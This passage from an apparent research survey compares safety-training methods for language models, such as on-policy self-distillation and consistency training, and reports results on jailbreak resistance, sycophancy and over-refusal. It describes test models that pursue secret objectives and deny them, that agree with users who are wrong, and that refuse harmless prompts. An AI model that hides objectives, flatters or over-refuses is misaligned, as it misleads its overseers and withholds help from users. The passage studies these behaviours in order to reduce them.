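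The experiment shows that a better loss on fixed data can match an on-policy method, so Fu and colleagues' comparison cannot show that all of OPSA's gain comes from training on current answers. But the experiment is not conclusive evidence against OPSA, because it covers only one small model, trained with LoRA. For harmful prompts, the teacher in Lee and colleagues' on-policy method received ThinkSafe's plain instruction to refuse, and for harmless prompts it received no instruction. The results on flip rate suggest that a stricter instruction would have made the student safer.

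### PolicyAlign: starting from a written policy

OPSA still needs a set of harmful prompts. *PolicyAlign* (June 2026) starts from a written safety policy alone, for cases where an organisation has new rules but no examples of people breaking them. A stronger model, such as GPT-5.4, writes requests that would violate the policy. The model being trained then learns by on-policy self-distillation, in which only the teacher sees the policy.

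Many of the invented requests are poor training material, so the method keeps those on which the policy changes the model's behaviour most. For each request $x$, the model writes one answer without the policy, $y_S$, and one with it, $y_T$. The score is

$$s(x) = \bar{\ell}(y_S \mid x) - \bar{\ell}(y_T \mid x)$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token under the model without the policy. If the list of poisons averages −0.3 and the policy-guided refusal averages −1.5, the dog question scores 1.2. A request that the model already refuses would score close to zero.

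This filter picks the requests whose safe answers are least probable under the model, which contradicts the advice to choose targets close to the model. It also does the opposite of SafeChain's strict rule, which discards the prompts most useful for training the model. With the filter, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct resisted 87.6% of attacks on WildJailbreak and 84.2% on another jailbreak test, compared with 74.1% and 72.0% when trained on the same number of randomly chosen requests.

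The next table gives the main results for that model. The attack column shows the average attack success rate on four safety tests, and the ability column shows the average score on three tests of knowledge, science and maths.

| Method | Attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts answered | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.52 | 94.4 | 43.79 |
| Policy in the prompt, no training | 19.29 | 85.2 | 44.86 |
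| Fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers | 8.03 | 81.6 | 38.04 |
| GRPO with a reward based on the policy | 7.50 | 82.0 | 43.62 |
| PolicyAlign | 6.95 | 88.8 | 44.58 |

PolicyAlign also had the lowest average attack rate on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-14B, and models trained with it answered more harmless prompts than those trained with the other methods. Fine-tuning lowered ability in all three models, while GRPO, which also trains on current answers, lowered it by less than a point. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' evidence that on-policy training limits forgetting. The comparison doesn't test training on fixed answers that the model wrote itself, because the fine-tuned models learned from another model's text.

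The method also worked for specialised rules. The harmfulness of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to unsafe requests, scored from 1 to 5, fell from 3.94 to 2.08 in law, from 4.29 to 2.21 in finance and from 1.75 to 1.10 in medicine. Accuracy on a test of medical knowledge fell from 58.9% to 57.3% with the method, compared with 46.0% after fine-tuning.

After training, the model was much safer without the policy in its prompt than the untrained model had been with it. This may be because PolicyAlign moves the teacher's parameters 1% of the way towards the student's after each update, so the teacher can become safer along with the student. Updating the teacher can also weaken reasoning. In *EOPSA*, copying the student's parameters into the teacher every 100 steps raised Qwen3-1.7B's average safety from 83.5% to 91.6% but lowered its reasoning average from 60.5 to 55.4. PolicyAlign avoided such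 a loss, perhaps because its general safety training lasted only 50 steps, with answers of at most 512 tokens, on models that do not reason at length before answering.

### EOPSA: shorter attempts and fewer tokens

*EOPSA* measures how often the teacher can still produce a safe answer after the student has started to comply with a harmful request, for example by writing "Sure, here are three poisons:". The student writes the first $t$ tokens, the teacher finishes the answer using its private instruction, and a safety guard judges the full answer. *EOPSA* calls the share of safe answers the teacher rescue rate, and finds that it drops sharply as the student's opening gets longer.

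EOPSA therefore limits the length of the student's attempts. Every 50 steps, it measures the rescue rate for openings of 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens, then sets the limit to the longest length with a rate of at least 75%. With Qwen3-1.7B, the limit began at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 at step 50, when the student was already writing safer openings.

The other change restricts the loss to tokens that concern safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between student and teacher, but 71% of those tokens had no clear connection with safety. Many reflected how the private instruction changed the teacher's wording. At each position, EOPSA compares the student's most probable token with the teacher's and keeps the position only if the pair matches one of three patterns: a turn away from the task ("The" becoming "But"), a move towards checking the request ("make" becoming "check"),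 or a word about harm or refusal, such as "illegal". A language model prepares the word lists for these patterns before training. About 2% of tokens remain, or between four and seven per answer in the three main models.

The table compares EOPSA with the researchers' own runs of OPSA and ThinkSafe. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests handled safely, the percentage of harmless prompts refused, and the reasoning average.

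| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 / 0.2 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 1.2 / 74.7 | 45.2 / 1.4 / 66.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 79.5 / 2.6 / 60.3 | 93.0 / 2.8 / 74.1 | 70.4 / 4.2 / 64.8 |
| OPSA | 88.7 / 10.6 / 59.9 | 96.7 / 6.4 / 73.6 | 93.4 / 12.6 / 65.7 |
| EOPSA | 91.2 / 6.2 / 61.7 | 98.1 / 6.2 / 74.3 | 96.1 / 14.6 / 66.7 |

EOPSA was the safest method on all three models and preserved reasoning slightly better than OPSA. On Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, it raised safety above 99% while reasoning fell by about half a point or less. Compared with plain on-policy self-distillation on the same amount of data, it halved the time spent generating responses and cut training time by 28%.

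The same runs weaken Fu and colleagues' claim that OPSA improves on ThinkSafe in both safety and reasoning. OPSA was again safer in all three models, but it also refused more harmless prompts in each and scored slightly lower on reasoning in two. The training settings may explain the difference, since Lee and colleagues' original ThinkSafe recipe uses LoRA, which changes the model less than the full training Fu and colleagues used.

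Restricting the loss to certain tokens improved safety more than limiting the length did. On Qwen3-1.7B, plain on-policy self-distillation reached 83.5% safety. Limiting the length alone raised this to 86.1%, restricting the loss alone to 89.2%, and doing both to 91.2%. All four versions trained on the model's current answers, so the choice of tokens in the loss can have a large effect on safety even when the answers are on-policy.

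Training on supposedly neutral tokens also produces much of the safety gain. Training only on positions where both copies ranked the same token highest, which EOPSA discards as neutral, raised safety from 54.4% to 79.3%. Training only on function words and punctuation raised it to 75.6%. The best result, 89.3%, came from training on the positions where the teacher moved towards checking the request, which averaged fewer than one token per answer.

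## How narrowly or broadly the safety behaviour is learned

The chatbot in the dog example might learn to refuse the exact question from its training set but still list poisons when someone rephrases it. Researchers measure breadth by testing a trained model on prompts that differ from the training examples, some slightly and others greatly.

| What differs from training | Dog example |
|---|---|
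| Wording | A user asks what to hide in a biscuit so that the dog next door stays quiet for good |
| Type of harm | A user asks how to damage the neighbour's car without getting caught |
| Pressure | The user says the poisons are for a crime novel, or insists that a vet has approved them |
| Length | The request comes after thirty friendly messages about dog training |
| Type of task | The model is running a shopping account and has to decide whether to order the poison |

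A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Most of the safety scores in earlier sections come from direct, single-message requests for harms that the training set may not have covered. These scores are little evidence of how safely a model behaves in long conversations or when it acts through tools.

### Wanted breadth and over-refusal

A model that refused everything would pass every test in the table. A test of breadth must therefore also include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as the worried owner's question about which foods are toxic to dogs.

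An experiment in *Safety for Whom?* shows that measuring only unsafe behaviour can give a misleading picture of how broadly a model has learned to be safe. After training on refusals of harmful political prompts, the model's rate of unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1% in the strongest version, but its refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The paper acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the safety gain from the rise in over-refusal.

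*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful prompts. The question about the dog contains the words "neighbour", "barks" and "treat", and a model trained to refuse it may learn to refuse other prompts because they contain those words. The proposed remedy is to extract such parts and build harmless prompts around them. In the experiments, 248 of these matched examples gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

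Who writes the answers to harmless prompts also affects how broadly a model refuses. When *Safety for Whom?* replaced externally written answers to these prompts with answers in the model's own style, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. In a separate comparison, the paper tested refusals on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts close to the boundary between the two. Adding similar examples to the training data cut refusals of the harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, but also lowered refusals of the harmful ones from 91.9% to 87.7%.

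The content of the refusals has a large effect too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares targets that only state a refusal, targets that only give reasons against helping, and targets that do both. For the dog question, a target that only gives reasons might explain that poison causes a slow and painful death and that using it is a crime, without saying "I can't help". The table shows the percentage of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered after training on 1,024 safety examples.

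| Target | Harmful prompts (AdvBench) | Harmless prompts (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 1 | 24 |
| Refusal and reasons | 0 | 36 |
| Reasons only | 3 | 71 |

More data widened the gap. With 256 examples, the model trained on bare refusals still answered 48% of the harmless prompts, while the one trained on refusals with reasons answered 71%. A bare refusal fits any prompt equally well, so the model can't learn from it which features of the request mattered. Reasons depend on the request, so the model can't produce them as easily for a harmless question.

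Bare refusals may also be easier to lose in later fine-tuning. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) finds that a model's responses to harmful prompts repeat one another far more than its responses to ordinary prompts do. It argues that a model learns such repetitive responses easily, but that later fine-tuning also overwrites them easily. The paper compares a fixed refusal with safety answers written for each prompt and with a fixed sentence unrelated to safety. The unrelated sentence is a control, because a model that learns it in the same way as the refusal may have learned the refusal only as a string of words.

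### Two predictions about familiar text

There are two plausible views of how a target's closeness to the model affects breadth, and they point in opposite directions.

On the first view, familiar wording helps. If the reviewer's refusal already sounds like the chatbot, only the decision to refuse is new, so training changes little else, and that decision applies equally to the neighbour's car. If the refusal is in an unfamiliar style, the model can lower its loss by learning the style or by memorising phrases that go with particular prompts.

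On the second view, familiar text changes the model too little for the safety behaviour to generalize. The model can fit a response close to its own with a small adjustment that works only on the training prompts. Unfamiliar text requires a larger change, which affects behaviour on more prompts. Forgetting and broad generalization would then both result from the larger change, so a method that prevented one would limit the other. De la Fuente and Conmy's results fit this view, since training on GPT-4.1's rewrites produced a stronger trait than training on the student's own rewrites but lowered accuracy on science questions more.

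Familiar wording doesn't reduce the part of the distance that comes from the decision to refuse. The second view is therefore most plausible when the model is already likely to refuse, because a familiar target then leaves it almost nothing to learn.

### On-Policy Consistency Training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to two versions of a prompt. The clean version usually gets good behaviour, while the altered version adds something that tends to spoil it, such as the user's wrong opinion or a cover story. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) studies one such method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The model answers the clean prompt, and the developer then trains it to give the same answer to the altered one. This is supervised fine-tuning on a fixed target that the model wrote itself.

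Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced the stored answers with current ones. In their method (OPCT), released in May 2026, the current model answers the altered prompt, and a frozen copy that sees the clean prompt scores each token:

$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

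Here $\tilde{x}$ is the altered prompt, $x$ is the clean one, and $y_t$ is the token the current model wrote. Suppose a user says that the answer to a multiple-choice question is C. The current model gives "C" a probability of 0.60, while the copy, whose prompt leaves out the remark, gives it 0.06. The score is log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes "C" less likely at that point. The reverse KL divergence is this score summed over the tokens of each answer and averaged over the model's own answers.

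OPCT needs a clean prompt that the model already answers well, though it doesn't need a written replacement. It therefore couldn't be used on the dog question as it stands, because the chatbot lists poisons even when the user asks plainly. The developer would have to give the copy a safety instruction, as OPSA does.

The experiments covered three kinds of failure. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, the researchers trained on 14,222 altered prompts based on 4,998 multiple-choice questions. The test used 2,000 other questions, with wrong hints drawn from 60 templates. For jailbreaks, the researchers trained on 100 harmful requests with cover stories and tested on 100 others.

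They then made the jailbreak test harder. For each trained model, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 15 of the 100 test requests, then tested it on 83 others. The attacker had eight sessions per request, with up to five attempts in each, and received the model's replies to its earlier attempts.

The hint rows in the table show how many percentage points more often a model chose the wrong option when the user suggested it than when nobody did. The attack rows show the percentage of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeded at least once.

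| Test and model | Before training | Fixed targets (BCT) | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong hint, Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Wrong hint, Nemotron-30B | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Wrong hint, gpt-oss-20b | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Trained attacker, Qwen3-4B | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Trained attacker, Qwen3-8B | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Trained attacker, gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figures for sycophancy are higher (15.4% before training, 11.2% with fixed targets and 8.1% with OPCT) because they include every choice of the suggested option, even the 5% to 6% of cases in which the model would have chosen it without a hint.

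The paper gives inconsistent figures for BCT against the trained attacker. The abstract says BCT defended against 87% of attacks on average, but the introduction says the attacker succeeded 87% of the time, which is probably a mistake. The attacker's average success rate is 5% in the main text, but the detailed results in the table average 9.6%. OPCT did better than BCT on both Qwen models whichever figures are right.

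The two methods performed almost equally well against the original cover stories, which did not adapt to the model. Training reduced the attack success rate from between 32% and 38% to at most 4.1% with BCT and 1.1% with OPCT. The advantage of OPCT therefore appeared only when the pressure differed from anything in the training set, and a test on new examples of the same kind of attack would not have shown it.

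The third experiment tested the model furthest from its training data. It used SAGE-Eval, a test of whether a model mentions a relevant danger that the user has overlooked. In one example, a parent asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, who could choke on them. During training, the frozen copy was given the relevant safety fact, while the current model received only the question. The training questions concerned medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, while the test questions concerned animals, children and outdoor activities. To pass, the model had to learn to recall dangers other than those it had trained on, without being prompted.

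OPCT scored higher than supervised fine-tuning on two of the three models and about the same on the other. Some of the gain could come from the models refusing more often, since a refusal counts as a pass. A companion set of harmless questions is used to check for this, but only one-sentence refusals count as failures. On that set, OPCT lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.89 to 0.81 and left the other two models at or above their starting scores.

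### What the comparison with fixed targets can show

Both methods in Han and colleagues' comparison used wording familiar to the model, because the model had also written the fixed targets, in reply to the clean prompt. The methods differed in whether the text came from the current model under the altered prompt. These results are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that familiar text helps the model learn the safety behaviour more broadly.

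That difference could matter for the same reason that a bad start matters in a refusal. A stored answer to the clean question never mentions the user's hint, so it gives the model no practice in dealing with one. Under OPCT, the model writes about the hint in its own attempts, and training uses the copy's scores to correct what follows. In a question about lung cancer, a user claimed that a leading expert had chosen saturated fat. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B worked out the right answer but still chose saturated fat. After OPCT, it correctly chose high-dose beta-carotene supplements.

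The amount of training also differed. In the jailbreak experiment, BCT used one stored answer for each of the 100 requests and made five passes through them for Qwen3-4B, or about 500 training examples in all. OPCT made 18 passes, with eight new answers to each request on each pass, or about 14,400 examples. BCT also used a learning rate ten times higher. A fixed set with eight answers to each request, trained at a lower learning rate, would have been a fairer comparison.

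BCT's perfect defence on gpt-oss-20b is not a success, because the model also stopped answering most ordinary questions correctly. Training cut its accuracy from 62.6% to 3.5% on the GPQA science questions and from 90.6% to 6.8% on competition maths. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model must usually have failed to give a usable answer, which would also keep it from helping an attacker. All the training requests were harmful, which would encourage the model to refuse everything.

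OPCT preserved most of gpt-oss-20b's ability, with scores of 57.6% on GPQA and 88.4% on maths, but it preserved less of Qwen3-8B's. After jailbreak training with OPCT, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 57.1% to 37.9% on GPQA and from 80.8% to 59.2% on maths. BCT led to lower scores on both tests, at 16.7% and 57.4%.

Training on answers from the current model made the safety behaviour generalize more broadly and usually caused less forgetting, which is evidence against the idea that broader generalization must come with more forgetting. The evidence covers new questions, new harms and new forms of pressure. Han and colleagues did not test long conversations or models that use tools.

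### Teaching a model to confess

Experiments on honesty have tested models further from their training data. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) introduced self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model to admit false statements when asked. In each training example, the user asks a factual question, such as what the death of cells through injury or disease is called, and the model answers either correctly (necrosis) or incorrectly (apoptosis). The user then asks whether that answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The dataset contains 385 factual questions, each used once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on both the first answer and the honest reply in every example.

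In the tests, which looked very different from this, GPT-4.1 had to complete an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a second objective. In one task, it booked travel for a group of visitors while favouring an expensive airline. In another, it tutored a user while trying to obtain the user's email address. After 20 to 150 turns, an interrogator asked the model whether it had a secret objective.

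The untrained model always denied having a hidden objective, while the trained model had an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true, and 1 is perfect. In response to follow-up questions, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. The training generalized unusually broadly, but it worked less well when the interrogator asked instead whether the model's responses had been harmful. F1 was then only 0.32 for one wording and 0.55 for another.

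Most of the transfer disappeared when Li and colleagues left the wrong answers in the context but trained only on the admissions. The model then revealed no details of its objective in any task. This is probably because GPT-4.1 had little to learn, since it already judged such answers correctly 99% of the time before training. If that accuracy stands in for the probability of an honest reply, making the reply certain requires a change of −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats.

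Training on the wrong answers gives the admissions something to correct. When Li and colleagues trained only on the first answers, half of them wrong, the model's accuracy in judging its answers fell from 99% to 72%. At 72%, the loss on the honest reply is 0.33 nats, about thirty times the loss at 99%. The full method trains on the answers and the admissions together, so the admissions keep correcting the model's shift toward dishonesty. This fits the second view of familiar text, since admissions the model would have made anyway taught it almost nothing that transferred.

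The instructions shown during training also affected breadth. In one version, Li and colleagues gave every training example a system prompt telling the model to admit mistakes in its answers to factual questions. The trained model revealed nothing about its hidden objective in two of the four tasks. With a broader prompt describing an assistant that values honesty above all else, it revealed more details in two tasks. A narrow instruction probably lets the model treat honest admissions as just following that instruction. This is a reason to remove the guiding prompt before training on a steered refusal, as ThinkSafe does.

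### Own mistakes and supplied mistakes

Teaching a model false answers may make it give more of them. In August 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this by having GPT-4.1 confess mistakes that it already made, and reported the result in a LessWrong post, *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on*.

They asked GPT-4.1 each question in MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions, ten times. They kept the questions it answered correctly between 40% and 80% of the time, so that both right and wrong answers were available. They then made a pair of datasets, one with wrong answers GPT-4.1 had given and the other with wrong options it had never chosen. Both used the same questions, format and wording of the confessions. They made one such pair with the multiple-choice options shown (594 questions) and another with free-form answers (488 questions).

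In the post, "on-policy" refers to the model's own mistakes and "off-policy" to supplied ones. Li and colleagues had used "on-policy" for any mistake the model learns to produce, including supplied ones. Strictly speaking, neither dataset is on-policy, because the researchers finalized all the text before training.

Training on supplied mistakes led to broader honesty than training the model on its own mistakes. On the tutoring tasks with hidden objectives, the model trained on supplied mistakes came close to a perfect F1 score, while the model trained on its own mistakes scored much lower. The gap was wider when the interrogator asked open-ended questions than when it asked directly about a hidden objective.

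The researchers also tested honesty under pressure on 100 new MMLU-Pro questions. They inserted a right or wrong answer as if the model had given it, then asked the model whether it had been truthful. The score is the percentage of wrong answers the model called untruthful minus the percentage of right answers it called untruthful. With no instruction, all the models did well, including the untrained one. When told to defend the answer, only the untrained model did badly. When told to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, the model trained on supplied mistakes scored 48, while the model trained on its own mistakes scored 5, the same as the untrained model.

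Training on supplied mistakes, however, reduced accuracy more. On factual questions that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly, the model trained on supplied mistakes was wrong 48% of the time, and the one trained on its own mistakes was wrong 11% of the time. The post gives two error rates for the untrained model, "essentially 0%" in the introduction and 9% in the results. Zero would be expected because the researchers chose questions it had answered correctly, and 9% could come from asking them again, but the post doesn't explain the difference. Training on its own mistakes therefore raised the model's error rate by either 2 or about 11 percentage points. Chaurasia and colleagues consider the increase from supplied mistakes serious enough to limit the method to auditing, where a separate copy of the model answers questions about its behaviour and never serves users.

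This experiment varied the source of the error but not of the confession, which was a short stock sentence in both datasets. It therefore doesn't show that a refusal written by a person or another model would transfer further than one the chatbot wrote. The text before the confession differed between the datasets. That text was itself a training target in the original method, and the high error rate suggests that it was here too.

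### Why supplied mistakes might transfer further

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations and found support for neither. The first was that a model believes its own mistakes, so confessing to them would contradict its beliefs and training on the confessions would not teach honesty. They compared wrong answers that GPT-4.1 gave 13% of the time on average with ones it gave 65% of the time, on equally difficult questions. If belief were the obstacle, training on the rarer mistakes should have transferred better. The two sets gave nearly the same F1 score on the hidden-objective tasks, well below the score with supplied mistakes.

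Li and colleagues had found that belief matters a great deal, using very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually in the same way. Training the model to disown those answers removed most of the transfer, and training it to stand by them and disown the true answers restored much of it. The two findings may be compatible, because Li and colleagues reversed which answers the model disowned, whereas the later experiment changed only how strongly the model believed the mistake. The later test was also small and used a single evaluation. It cannot rule out that any belief at all in the wrong answer weakens the lesson, because the model's belief in a supplied mistake is almost zero by design.

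The results didn't fit the second explanation, that the model had learned a narrow habit of disowning its own answers. A model with that habit should have disowned its own mistakes and accepted other wrong answers, but both trained models rejected unfamiliar wrong answers 89% of the time. The model trained on its own mistakes disowned mistakes of that kind 47% of the time, compared with 27% for the other model. It had learned the behaviour it was trained on, but that behaviour didn't extend to hidden objectives.

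This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the second view of familiar text. A model that tends to defend its own mistakes would presumably find it improbable to confess them, so training on those confessions should have changed it a lot. Yet the training transferred poorly, so the size of a change can't be the only thing that determines how broadly it generalizes.

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, another LessWrong post, suggests a distinction that might help. Training can teach behaviour that a model represents as deceptive, or it can teach a link between a question and a false statement that the model does not treat as deception. GPT-4.1 probably recognises that an option it never chooses is false, so giving that answer would be closer to lying, and admitting it closer to confessing a lie. Learning to admit an honest mistake is different and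 has little bearing on secret objectives. Nobody has tested this reading on the two datasets, and GPT-4.1 is a closed model, so outside researchers can't examine its internal representations.

A difference in obedience could also explain some of the gap between the two models. In all the tests that separated them, a system prompt told the model to conceal something, so a model that obeyed system prompts less would appear more honest. Li and colleagues had found that their training reduced obedience to system instructions from 72% to 61% when these conflicted with the user's. The wrong answers caused the drop, not the admissions. They doubt that lower obedience explains most of their results. But if supplied mistakes weaken obedience more than the model's own mistakes do, some of the gap between 48 and 5 is due to obedience rather than honesty. The August post does not report a test of obedience.

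All the results come from one model and mostly from one random seed, so a second training run might give a different gap. Chaurasia and colleagues say the most important next step is to replicate the results on other models and seeds.

### Unsafe turns in flagged conversations

A developer usually removes the unsafe reply from a flagged conversation, but has to keep it when the correction refers to it. Suppose the chatbot lists poisons, and the user then asks which one a vet would be least likely to detect. A useful correction would say that the first reply was wrong and refuse to continue, which makes sense only if the list stays in the context.

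The developer must then decide whether to also train on the list of poisons. Some training software raises the probability of every assistant reply unless the developer excludes it. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Li and colleagues used, lets developers give each reply a weight of 0 or 1. A weight of 1 would train the model to produce the list. A developer who replaces the last reply in a long conversation can also train the model on an unsafe earlier reply by overlooking it.

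The honesty experiments cover three of the four possible combinations.

| Wrong answer | Also a training target | In the context only |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Broad honesty, many new factual errors | Little transfer |
| Model's own | Little transfer, few new factual errors | Neither study tested this |

For safety, the top left combination would mean training the chatbot to write harmful answers so that it could learn to retract them. With factual errors, GPT-4.1 learned the false answers as well as the confessions, which suggests that the chatbot could also learn to give the harmful answers. If it lists poisons and then apologises, the user already has the list. The developer should therefore give the unsafe reply a weight of 0, even if the correction then transfers less widely.

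Leaving the unsafe reply in the context may work better for safety than it did for honesty. GPT-4.1 already admitted to false answers 99% of the time before training, so training on admissions could change little. A chatbot that has just listed poisons may be quite likely to answer the follow-up question too, in which case training it to refuse could change its behaviour much more.

The current model might never write an unsafe reply found in an old log, in which case that reply is a supplied mistake. Sampling a new reply from the current model would put the example in the bottom right combination. OPSA and OPCT come close to that case, because they correct what follows the model's own unsafe opening and are not designed to make that opening more likely. Both methods improved resistance to attacks unlike those in training, so a model can apparently learn fairly broad safety behaviour from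 its own unsafe text without learning to produce more of that text.

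## What a model cannot write for itself

The case for training a model on its own safety answers assumes that the model can produce the right answer with a suitable prompt, that a filter can recognise that answer, and that a rewrite preserves the original author's content. If any of these assumptions is false, the model learns a wrong or incomplete answer in its own usual wording.

### Knowledge the model already has

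A prompt changes which answers are probable, so it can bring out knowledge the model has but seldom uses. This is why refusal steering works on common harms. Lee and colleagues caution that the method depends on some earlier safety training, which a base model, trained only to predict text, may lack.

Retrying can produce an acceptable response when the first attempt fails. *Safety for Whom?* trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. One steered attempt per prompt produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 prompts, or 19.88% of the set. After up to four rounds of new attempts with increasingly strong instructions, only 79 prompts still had no acceptable refusal.

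No number of retries will reliably produce a fact the model lacks. Suppose the council in the dog example opened a new phone line for noise complaints last month. The chatbot may invent a number, and a filter that checks for the right one would reject every wrong guess. A company rule written after the model's training raises the same problem. Filtering adds information about which answers are right, but it can only select from answers the model writes.

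The missing information therefore has to come from outside, usually through the private text that the guiding copy of the model sees. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) represents this in a simplified mathematical model as "context strength", which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the private text alone moves the untrained model towards the desired behaviour. At 0, the guiding copy starts with no advantage over the student. Shenfeld and colleagues found that fuller private text helped when they taught a model new facts. Accuracy reached 89% when the guiding copy saw both an article and a worked answer, and 75% when it saw only the article.

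A judgement is harder to supply than a fact, because experts may disagree about it. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two trainee clinical psychologists decide what a chatbot's replies in mental-health conversations must contain. In 80 of 94 cases, the two agreed on whether a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, was necessary, but they agreed on the exact severity in only 59. They also decided that a reply may name or explain a medicine but never give a dose. A model can put such a rule into words, but someone with the authority to decide has to choose it.

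### Correct answers that depend on a hint

Private text can make a model's answers correct and still make them bad training targets. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave R1-Distill-7B different amounts of help with 100 maths problems that it usually got wrong. They counted how many times it used ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

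| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct answers | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Its own earlier answer, written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model separately on two sets of 800 correct answers. The model had written both sets itself, one without help and the other with the full solution in view. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers and to 20.2% after training on the guided ones. On MATH-500, it fell from 92.2% to 90.9% and 65.5%, respectively.

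Kim and colleagues argue that a model with the solution in front of it has no need to check its work or consider alternatives. Its answers show reasoning that works only when the solution is visible, and training teaches the model to reason that way without the solution. To test this, they ran GRPO with a penalty for each word expressing doubt. The answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. The penalty may also have removed useful reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much expressions of doubt matter by themselves.

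R1-Distill-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 still fell by about 40% with on-policy training, in which the current student model wrote the attempts and a copy of it, given the full solution, scored them. Removing the reasoning from the solution made the drop smaller. Slowly updating the copy's parameters toward the student's made it larger, probably because the copy became more confident as the student did.

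In earlier work, the same method had improved chemistry scores while also shortening the answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems were. The chemistry training and test questions came from the same six main types. The maths training covered about 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests used unfamiliar ones, for which self-checking matters more.

An instruction that calls a prompt harmful reveals the verdict, much as a solution reveals the answer to a maths problem. A model reasoning under that instruction may never consider that someone asking about poisons could be a worried dog owner. A model trained on that reasoning might decide to refuse too early, which would increase over-refusal. This is a conjecture, because Kim and colleagues tested only maths. An instruction to refuse also reveals much less than a full solution does, and ThinkSafe used such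 an instruction and mostly preserved reasoning scores.

### Teachers with nothing new to offer

On-policy training can also fail because the teacher has too little new to teach the student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy training in which a different model scores the student's attempts. The student, R1-Distill-1.5B, learned nothing useful from R1-Distill-7B, a stronger model from the same family. It did learn from JustRL-1.5B, a copy of the student that had been improved through reinforcement learning but was slightly weaker than the 7B model, and it closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and that teacher.

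The researchers then used JustRL-1.5B as the student. Training it with its own earlier version as the teacher removed everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. Training it with R1-Distill-7B had almost the same effect, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that the student copies the teacher's way of reasoning, regardless of the teacher's test scores.

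In on-policy safety training, the teacher is often just an earlier version of the student with a private instruction added. If the instruction has no effect on some prompt, training could pull the student back towards its old unsafe behaviour.

Li, Zuo and colleagues also found that on-policy training worked poorly when the teacher and student reasoned too differently. First fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's stored answers led to better results than on-policy training alone. The extra data may explain part of the gain, but the experiment is evidence against always choosing the text closest to the model's own. Text from another model can prepare a student to learn from corrections that it otherwise could not.

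The teacher also helped less when it took over later in the student's attempt. Its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after the first 1,000 tokens, but only two points higher after 16,000. *EOPSA* found a similar pattern for safety, with the teacher correcting fewer answers as the unsafe opening grew longer.

The private text has to add something the student lacks, but text that reveals too much produces answers with too little reasoning. In Kim and colleagues' table, private text that gave a solution without its reasoning more than doubled the share of correct answers and kept most of the expressions of doubt. A safety developer might similarly give the model the missing fact or rule and leave it to work out the reply.

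### Errors in the filter

Filters work best on narrow questions. A program can compare the final numbers in two arithmetic answers almost perfectly. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a specialised filter that detected 99.0% of mental-health crises and correctly passed 99.2% of other messages on its makers' own 1,800-example test.

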